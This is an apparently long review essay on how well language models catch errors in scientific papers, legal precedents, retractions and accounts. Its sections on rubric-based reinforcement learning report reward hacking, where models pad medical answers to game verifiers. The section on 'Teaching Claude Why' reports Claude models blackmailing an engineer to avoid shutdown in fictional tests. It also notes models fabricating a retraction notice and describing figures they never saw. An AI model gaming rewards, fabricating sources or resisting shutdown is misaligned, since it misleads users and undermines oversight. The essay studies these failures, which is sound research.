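The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs and look up papers. With the short request, the agent read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts to check it. It wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the long instructions, and detection rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

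The model was the same in both cases, so it could already carry out the checks, but the short request did not prompt it to do so. When asked for a review, the model seems to write text that looks like one without doing the checks it does when asked for them. Part of the gap may arise because a referee can notice a wrong digit and reasonably decide not to mention it, but that can't explain why the agent wrote no scripts.

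Detection also depends heavily on the type of error. The two models Alharbi tested did best on invalid statistical claims, such as a statement that a method "significantly outperforms" another with p = 0.08. By convention, a result is significant only if p is below 0.05, so a reader can spot the problem from that sentence alone. Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of these errors when it had only the text. Neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising. Finding that error requires comparing two parts of the paper.

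Teo and colleagues measured how far each contradiction was from the paper's main claims by counting links in a graph of its argument. With one review, their system found 61% of contradictions in the main claims themselves but only 14% of those three links away. This may just be because minor contradictions seem less worth reporting.

When a model catches a citation error, it is hard to tell whether it checked the source or relied on memory. GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 18% of citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the model knew the machine-learning literature better, and more of the errors there could be caught with general knowledge, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper. A system that had to open every cited paper did about equally well in both fields, catching 47% and 53%. Claude Code never opened the cited astrophysics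 papers, though it could have.

Litvak found that all systems had trouble noticing missing information. No system found seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (a public plan filed before the study) and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the successful ones. Reviewers routinely ask about unreported measures, and asking doesn't require close reading, so even a model that was only good at imitating careful reviewers should sometimes have asked.

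### False alarms and unrealistic errors

A system can also find more errors by making more comments. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. The weakest system made 125 comments and caught 30, so a larger share of its comments identified a planted error. Many of GPT-5.5's other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked whether they did.

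Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by running every system on clean copies of the papers and having other models and programs judge the criticisms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of criticisms were clearly false. With long instructions, GPT-5.5's rate was 3.4% in astrophysics and about 13% in machine learning, so it did not reach its high scores by objecting to everything. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. In astrophysics, 30% of those from the stronger systems failed the checks, and in machine learning 67% did.

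Some planted errors may not be real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* inspected 40 of its own by hand and judged that only 33 were definitely errors, so a perfect reviewer might score below 100%. Planted errors can also be too easy to find. People who read 50 of the contradictions in Teo and colleagues' test thought that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, which could help a model spot them.

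Real errors seem harder to find than planted ones, at least for that system. Teo and colleagues gave it 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of mistakes. Its reviews identified the acknowledged problem exactly in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. Some withdrawal notices were too vague to match confidently, and many of the papers were long mathematics or physics papers, which the system was not designed to review. Even so, a high score on planted errors does not predict how many mistakes a model would find in ordinary submissions.

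### What human reviewers miss

Medical journals planted errors in papers long before anyone tested language models this way. In 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published a trial in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Only 10% noticed four or more, and 16% noticed none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help them notice more.

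*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 of the journal's reviewers on three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Between the first paper and the second, some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a training package at home, and a control group did neither. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect.

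These results are a rough guide to what a typical review contains, but they don't support a direct comparison between people and machines. The human trials used faults in the design and reporting of medical studies, while many of the errors in the recent tests are altered numbers, equations or claims. Nobody in those tests gave the same altered papers to ordinary reviewers under normal conditions, so reviewers of machine-learning papers might catch more than the medical reviewers did, or they might almost always miss a changed digit.

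### Imitating a process that misses most errors

If most reviews overlook most errors, a model that imitates reviews perfectly will overlook most errors too. Suppose 30% of reviewers would mention a certain flaw. A model that predicts reviews perfectly will give a 30% probability to mentioning it, so if the model samples from its predictions, it will mention the flaw 30% of the time. If it always writes what is most likely, it will never mention the flaw, because most reviewers don't.

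Supervised fine-tuning adds to the problem because each training review that misses an error makes the model more likely to miss similar ones. When a review doesn't mention a passage, the training data doesn't show whether the reviewer checked it and found it sound or never looked at it. Training on more reviews of the same quality would therefore help the model imitate reviewers more accurately, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at finding errors.

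This may help explain why models fine-tuned on reviews find so few errors, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The models found 1% to 5% of errors, far fewer than the quarter to a third that the medical reviewers found. Even allowing for the different kinds of error, the models don't seem to have learned to connect complaints to flaws as well as ordinary reviewers do. Because the models are small, checking whether two distant passages agree may be too hard for them, while the usual wording of a complaint is easy to learn.

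Alharbi's study shows that models can write reviews without checking what is in the paper. Half of the reviews they wrote from text alone described figures they had not received, even though the instructions told them to mark figures as impossible to assess. Their scores also barely differed between groups of papers. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to a group of clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to a group of clearly accepted ones, while both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they saw only the text.

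Readers can't be relied on to notice such problems. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI-written reviews to its process for 2026 and surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. That preference may be justified, since the system also caught more planted errors than its underlying model did alone. But the survey could only reflect errors that respondents noticed.

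The best general models do more than repeat stock complaints. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 91% in the machine-learning papers. It could not have found two swapped digits by repeating a stock phrase, and it could not have remembered the correct versions because the papers were newer than its training data. It must have compared numbers within each paper or recalculated them.

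None of these studies shows where GPT-5.5 got that ability. It could have come from reviews, from the much larger body of text that works through calculations and arguments, or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with peer reviews in its training data and one without, and give both the same papers with planted errors. Fang and colleagues came closest by using the same small model throughout, and the systems that only imitated examples found the fewest errors.

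## Do models know when a precedent or a published finding has been overturned?

In the studies with planted errors, nobody told the model where the mistake was, but courts and journals announce some mistakes publicly, by overruling a decision or retracting a paper. A model can identify such a mistake in three ways. It may recall from training that the decision or paper no longer stands, find the correction in a source and act on it, or work out what was wrong with the original. A model that only recalls the correction has learned a product of error correction. Working out what was wrong requires an error-correction procedure, and looking up the correction is a more modest procedure that lawyers carry out every day.

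### How lawyers check that a case is still good law

In common-law countries such as the United States, judges decide new cases by following precedents, which are earlier decisions on similar facts. A court that *overrules* a precedent declares that courts should no longer follow it, as the Supreme Court did with *Swift* in 1938. More often, a court *distinguishes* a precedent, finding that it doesn't apply because the new case differs in some way that matters. The precedent still stands. Courts can also criticize a precedent or refuse to extend it.

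A lawyer who relies on an overruled case can lose the argument, so lawyers check whether a case is still "good law" before they cite it. They usually use a commercial service called a citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite. Its editors read later decisions, label how each one treats the earlier case, and attach coloured warning flags. However, *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites a 2018 comparison by Paul Hellyer in which the main citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

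### Finding an overruling in a long opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can do part of the editors' job. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later case, including any dissents. These texts had a median length of 17,607 words. The models had to name the overruled case, confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case overruled the later one.

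| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The marking was strict. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and a model that named only one of them got no credit.

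Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow heuristics, such as comparing dates, instead of understanding the opinions. A model can reject the reversed claim by comparing dates or by answering "false" every time. But when asked which case the Court overruled, the two best models were right more than 70% of the time, and comparing dates isn't enough to pick out that case from the many earlier ones in an opinion.

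Another explanation is that long documents are hard to read. These opinions state the overruling openly, so a reader who finds the right sentence needs little legal understanding to name the case. The weakest models apparently failed even at that. The longest opinion has 116,455 words and probably exceeded GPT-5's limit, which the researchers list as 128,000 tokens (pieces of text), because English text usually takes more than one token per word. But the median opinion fits easily, and GPT-5 still failed to name the overruled case in more than a quarter of the pairs. The researchers broke down their results by date but not by length, so we can't tell how much length matters.

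Neither explanation accounts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It named the overruled case in 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling in only 100, so it failed to confirm at least 73 of the overrulings it had named. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 almost never did, but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings. The scores therefore depend partly on how the researchers asked the question.

GPT-5 also did much worse on older cases. It named the overruled case in 82% of pairs when the overruling came after 1953, 54% when it came between 1882 and 1953, and 35% when it was earlier. The researchers attribute this to archaic language and mostly modern training data. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the same old opinions and fell only from 75% to 65%. The oldest group has just 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini eleven. GPT-5's drop in the middle period is stronger evidence because it rests on 65 pairs.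 GPT-5 may have already known about many of the famous modern overrulings, in which case its score reflects both memory and finding the answer in the text. Giving the cases invented names would show how much it remembered.

### Telling an overruling from a milder response

A citator's editors also have to decide how serious a later court's response is. Demir and Canbaz tested language models on this task with 239 citations from Hellyer's study, all of which at least one citator had flagged as negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with five broad categories, choosing an acceptable one 79.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with 16 finer labels, at 67.7%.

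These scores are less impressive because most of the citations were of one kind. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable category for 156 of the 239 citations, so a model that always chose it would score 65%. With the finer labels, a model that always chose "distinguished" would score about 55%.

The models were less reliable on the kinds of court response that matter most to a lawyer. GPT-5-mini recognized only two of the six direct overrulings, but 13 of the 18 responses in which the later court merely noted that the case was no longer good law because of an overruling. In another case, a court corrected a claimant's exaggerated reading of the precedent *Kail v. Heckler*. A model recognized that the judge was correcting something but mistakenly reported that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

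Shorter documents might make this task easier than the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the results can't show whether they do, because Demir and Canbaz describe the models' input as the paragraphs about the earlier case in one place and as the whole opinion in another.

### When a real citation is the wrong one

A model can cite law that is still in force and get the answer wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say yes and cite a genuine rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but the next part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

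Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to check five things about each important legal claim: whether its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, was current on the relevant date, and has the legal force the answer gives it. An overruled case typically fails the check for being current, so a model that learned to avoid overruled cases could still fail the other four and give bad advice. They piloted the scheme on 18 answers they had written themselves. This shows how the scheme would work but doesn't measure how often models make these mistakes.

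Models that work from memory often fail before they get to whether a case has been overturned, because they can't reliably recall its citation. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on recalling American case citations without looking them up. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time.

The best current models are much better at remembering statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and marked the answers out of 10 by Thai bar examination standards. The models answered from memory, then with a tool for searching the law in force at the time of the decision, and then with the sections the court had relied on.

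| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none, while a small open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recalled little Thai law but searched so well that giving it the right sections did not improve its results. Qwen3-8B never used the search tool.

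Extra training on legal material sometimes improved models' use of search and the court's sections without adding knowledge. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of a Chinese model, scored slightly lower than the original from memory (2.91 against 3.08) but higher with search (5.43 against 4.80) and with the court's sections (6.48 against 5.89). But OpenThai 2.0 Legal, trained on Thai legal text, stopped searching altogether, and its score with the search tool fell from 1.45 to 0.87.

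### Changing the law to see whether the answer changes

A model can score well on real cases without applying the law it was given, because court decisions are public and it may have seen the case and its outcome in training. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models on invented statutes. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) found that an early OpenAI model did poorly on straightforward questions about very simple invented laws.

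Altering a real statute is a harder test because the answer the model memorized is now wrong. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) altered laws in 31 ways, such as widening the range of people a law covered, removing a condition or changing the length of a sentence, and compared models' predictions of the court's judgment before and after each change. The models were reliable when the judgment should have stayed the same but did poorly when it should have changed, which would also happen if they ignored the new text.

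Language models coped better with changed sentences than with other changes. All the models did worse when a revision was implicit than when it was explicit, and Han and colleagues suggest that the models were matching keywords. *Task Matters* (2025) found a similar reliance on memory in a more general setting. Models kept using memorized knowledge when they were supposed to rely on a supplied text, and kept using the text when they were supposed to rely on memory.

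Thai law provides a natural version of the altered-statute test. Of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, about half cite law that has since changed. In a case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a social security payment. Siblings had no right to it until the law was amended in 2015, so a model that applies the amended text to this case will wrongly approve the claim.

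The researchers gave 13 open-weight models either the old or the current text of the sections the courts had cited. A model that ignored the text would do equally well with both, and a model that reacted to any unfamiliar wording would score lower even when the rule was the same.

| Difference between the two texts | Questions | Points lost with the current text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
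| The amendment changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |

The size of the edit doesn't explain this result. Small edits that changed the rule lowered scores by 0.21 points on average, while large edits that changed only the wording lowered them by 0.05. Having the wrong text generally hurt the better models more, probably because they relied on it more. This is good evidence that the models applied the rule in front of them, although most of the effect was on their reasoning. When the cited law had changed but was still in force, the old text raised the models' agreement with the court's verdict only from 57.6% to 59.2%.

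A model that follows any text it receives would pass an altered-statute test, but it would fail a test of whether it can judge a text's reliability. For such a test, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about pairs of European Union acts in which, for example, one act repeals or corrects the other. They then altered the documents they gave the models, for instance by changing the date on which a rule took effect. The instructions allowed the models to discount misleading text, but the models tended to rely on it even when it conflicted with what they had learned, and larger models did so more.

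### Knowing the rule without using it

When a legislature changes the law, the old version often still governs earlier events. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the law of 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose the right version, using Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to identify the provisions that applied.

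All nine models scored above 70% on cases governed by the new code and below 25% on cases governed by the old law. Most errors came from applying the new code to old-law cases. Yet the models did well on direct questions about both versions. They were right 88% to 100% of the time when asked which of two statutes a provision came from, and they scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each version applies.

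A short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law was retroactive helped most of the models, even though it didn't tell them which version of the law to choose. On old-law cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13% to 50% at its medium reasoning setting, and GPT-5.4's rose from 24% to 42% at its high setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less, going from 1% to 11% at its maximum setting. Some of these models had an ability that they didn't use unprompted, like the coding agent that wrote scripts to check papers only after it received detailed instructions.

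Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that the reminder did more than make the models favour older law, which would by itself raise scores on old-law cases. The correlation between the models' scores on these cases and their scores on a programming test was 0.19 without the reminder and 0.70 with it. A blanket preference for older law wouldn't obviously help strong reasoners more than weak ones. The clearest check would be to give the same reminder with new-law cases and count how many right answers become wrong.

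### Retracted papers

Researchers have no routine for catching retractions as well established as the lawyer's check that a case is still good law, so a model that misses a retraction may pass the error on. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All the papers had received a lot of public attention, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they could draw only on their training.

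| Model | Retracted papers recognized |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models recognized the same 14 retracted papers, while guessing would have produced agreement on about one at most. They also wrongly labeled very few of the 34,070 unretracted papers as retracted. The models had retained some information about retractions from training, but most of it was missing or the question did not bring it out. When a model wrongly classified a paper as not retracted, its explanation was often that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that it had looked for a label in the text instead of using what it had learned in training.

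Even when the models correctly said that a paper had been retracted, their explanations were usually partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma 3 correctly described a famous paper on superconductivity as retracted, but attributed the journal's decision to reproducibility problems and fabricated data, which are typical reasons for a retraction. The official notice said that the paper had misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

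A model can learn to imitate the results of error correction without learning the procedure, and one invented retraction notice shows this especially clearly. A model wrote a full notice for a mathematics paper that nobody had retracted. Everything in it except the paper's title was false, including the journal name, the list of earlier papers that the authors had supposedly copied, the reference to publishing-ethics guidelines and the editor's job title at the end.

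These results apply only to three open-weight models working offline. A chatbot with web access could find a paper's status if it searched for it, but Thelwall's study doesn't test that. The larger gains in recalling Thai statutes suggest that newer models might also recall more retractions.

### Can models see why something was wrong?

The studies mostly measure remembering and looking up, and several mix the two.

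| Study | What the models received | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thelwall | A paper's title and abstract | Remembering a retraction |
| Zhang and colleagues | The opinion that overruled a precedent | Finding a stated overruling, perhaps with help from memory |
| Demir and Canbaz | All or part of a later opinion | Interpreting a court's response to a precedent |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | A question alone, with a search tool or with the statute | Remembering, finding and applying the law, each in turn |
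| Han and colleagues | A case and an altered statute | Acting on a change in the law |
| Huang and colleagues | The facts and claims of a case | Remembering two versions of the law and choosing between them |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Altered legal documents | Judging whether a source deserves trust |

None of these studies tests whether a model can identify what was wrong with a decision before a court overrules it. A suitable test would use precedents that courts overruled after the model's training ended, mixed with similar precedents that courts have since upheld. The model would receive only the original opinion and material from before the overruling, and would have to identify which precedents were unsound and explain why. The upheld precedents would show whether the model finds fault with everything. This is a risk because Thelwall also asked the three models about errors in unretracted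 papers, and Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of them in every journal.

Court overrulings would be an imperfect guide to which precedents were mistaken. *Erie* rested partly on disputed legal history, and a court may also overrule a precedent because its new judges hold different values. Retractions are also imperfect test material, because journals often retract papers for invented data or ethical violations that no reader could detect from the text. Planted errors can avoid both problems, so they are a better test of whether a model can spot a mistake on its own.

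## Do models apply professional standards or recite them?

Professional standards are instructions for not repeating past mistakes. Language models can recite many accounting rules and clinical guidelines, but applying a rule to accounts or patients not described in the manual requires more than recall.

### How a false entry can pass a good check

Bookkeepers regularly compare the cash balance in a company's own records, called the ledger, with the balance on its bank statement. The two rarely match, so the bookkeeper has to explain every difference, a process called reconciliation. Suppose the ledger shows $50,000 and the bank statement shows $51,400.

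| | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before checking | $50,000 | $51,400 |
| Cheque that a supplier has not cashed yet | | −$3,000 |
| Deposit that the bank has not credited yet | | +$1,200 |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | −$40 | |
| Customer's payment of $480 entered as $840 | −$360 | |
| Balance after checking | $49,600 | $49,600 |

The wrongly entered payment is the hardest item to find. After the bookkeeper accounts for the cheque, the deposit and the fee, $360 is still unexplained. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Because 360 is a multiple of nine, an experienced bookkeeper would look for swapped digits, using a rule of thumb drawn from past corrections.

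A bookkeeper in a hurry could instead enter a "miscellaneous expense" of $360, an invented balancing figure that accountants call a plug. Both balances would still come to $49,600, and the check would pass. But the company never had that expense, and the customer's account would still show $360 too much, which the company might later refund. Anyone testing a model on this task therefore has to look at the entries behind the totals.

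AccountingBench, by the research team Penrose Labs, is close to this example. It measures how well models can close the books of a real business, which means completing the checks and adjustments that finalize a period's accounts. It uses a year of the company's financial data, so a false entry in one month can distort later balances. Popular models failed, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*.

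*Finch* covers a wider range of office work. Its 172 workflows come from real emails and spreadsheets, many from the energy company Enron, and involve 1,710 spreadsheets with 27 million cells. GPT 5.1 Pro, the best model tested, passed 38.4% of the workflows and averaged 16.8 minutes on each, according to Papernotes' *Finch*, a summary of the study. That model is now about a year old. The score is only loose evidence about accounting standards, because the workflows also include budgeting and trading, and a model can fail one by losing track of data in a huge spreadsheet.

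*AuditBench* tests the use of standards more directly. It combines real financial tables with synthetic transactions, and models have to match errors in the financial statements to the accounting standards they violate. The models were weak at explaining the errors they detected, citing the relevant standard and revising the statements. If they had only learned to recite standards, citing the right one should have been among the easier parts, but they seem to have detected only that some figures disagreed.

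### Turning a standard into a reward

Medical advice has no bank balance for a program to compare it with. Developers therefore use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Experts write some of them and language models write others. A verifier reads a model's answer and decides which criteria it meets. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

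reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria. One answer correctly tells the parents to go to hospital and meets two other criteria, so it scores 0.3. Another never mentions the hospital but includes eight lesser points, such as giving the baby enough to drink, and scores 0.8. Like the invented expense, the extra advice improves the number without fixing the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as pervasive.

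A model can also gain reward because the verifier credits answers for criteria they don't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open-weight model on medical and science questions and had three leading models recheck the verifier's decisions on criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for the medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With a stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across all the experiments, the answer met only part of a criterion that had more than one requirement.

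Some of the improvement was real. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which they had not used in training. It contains 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving until the end of training. The model trained with the weaker verifier reached its best score less than halfway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

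But a stronger verifier could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger verifier. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

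A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding faults or getting facts right.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| The answer avoids a fault or is factually correct | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

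The second row matters more for error correction, and training produced no improvement there. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance of the two.

### Does adding up the criteria cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answer raised it by about one. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit its most important recommendation, name one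 more checklist item and still receive a higher reward.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. They scored it on HealthBench's rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics, and on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. The physicians' criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral. Another language model scored the answers in both cases. MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam, so it needs no rubric.

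| Training | HealthBench rubrics | Separate physician criteria | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 35.1 | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, criteria added up | 31.9 | 26.0 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, criteria grouped (ProRubric) | 34.7 | 36.8 | 65.1 |

When the reward was the sum of the criteria, the model did better on rubrics like those it had trained on, but its score on the physicians' separate criteria fell by half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One required that the answer not bury the referral in a long text.

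Fine-tuning on example answers gave the best result on the physicians' criteria and the worst on the exam. The examples came from the same collection as the rubrics, so the source material does not explain the exam result. These results are more evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches imitation and reinforcement learning teaches procedures.

The researchers' method, ProRubric, groups the criteria into a few stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a stage only if it meets all the criteria in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. How the reward combines the criteria matters, because the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9 even when the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them. Training the model to write answers 42% shorter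 raised it only to 27.1.

It is probably only part of the problem, though. ProRubric still left the model far below its untrained score of 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the gap to the reward still adding up the stages. But when the researchers merged all the stages into one all-or-nothing requirement, which leaves nothing to add up, the model scored 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation fits this result better. If the criteria barely penalize unnecessary material, a model can pad its answers no matter how the reward combines the criteria.

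The results in science are more encouraging. Training on science rubrics with the criteria added up raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by 3.6 points, and that of a model twice the size by 6.9. The science criteria often require a derivation, so a model can't meet them just by mentioning the right term. Naming a checklist item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 trials. Rubrics may teach more when a model can meet the criteria only by working through the problem. But the science model's score for appropriateness fell by 11.2 points, apparently because it added correct material that nobody had asked for.

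Researchers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit by changing them during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward for each question, so a model can't rely on the same trick to earn credit every time. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria while keeping their original purpose. This is closer to what the auditing board did when it rewrote its going-concern standard after company failures, except that the revisions happen during training.

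### Do reasons transfer better than examples?

Rubrics list what experts want but often leave out the reasons. A model that learned why plugs (unsupported figures entered to make accounts balance) are harmful might avoid them even where no rule mentions them. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether teaching reasons helps in this way, in a series of experiments on ethical conduct rather than accounting.

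In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with older Claude models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on each of several sets of conversations and measured how often it then misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Training conversations | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
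|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI makes the right choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More conversations with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that reasons help. The AI avoided the unethical option in both sets of conversations, but in one set it also explained its values. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when every set had the same number of conversations.

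However, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, even with the larger set of reasoned answers. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also been trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

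Both the advice and the better dilemma conversations included reasons, so reasons alone can't explain why the advice generalised better. The setting may have helped because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma, so the model could not simply learn how to act in one type of story. Answer quality also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

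An accounting version of the experiment could separate these effects. One copy of a model would train on correct reconciliations, and another on the same reconciliations with each entry explained. Both would then reconcile an unfamiliar set of accounts in which entering an unsupported figure (a plug) would make the balances agree.

### Reciting a constitution

*Claude's Constitution* is the nearest thing Claude has to a professional code. It describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

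Kutasov and colleagues recognized that a model might memorize the constitution and still not act on it. To check, they compared experimental models trained on different amounts and mixtures of these documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content. But training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

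In the same work, later reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to the open-ended questions. Models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". That difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can describe the character Anthropic wants without consistently taking it on.

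Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic account of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and highlighted the ones that worked surprisingly well, while Lindsey described what often happens.

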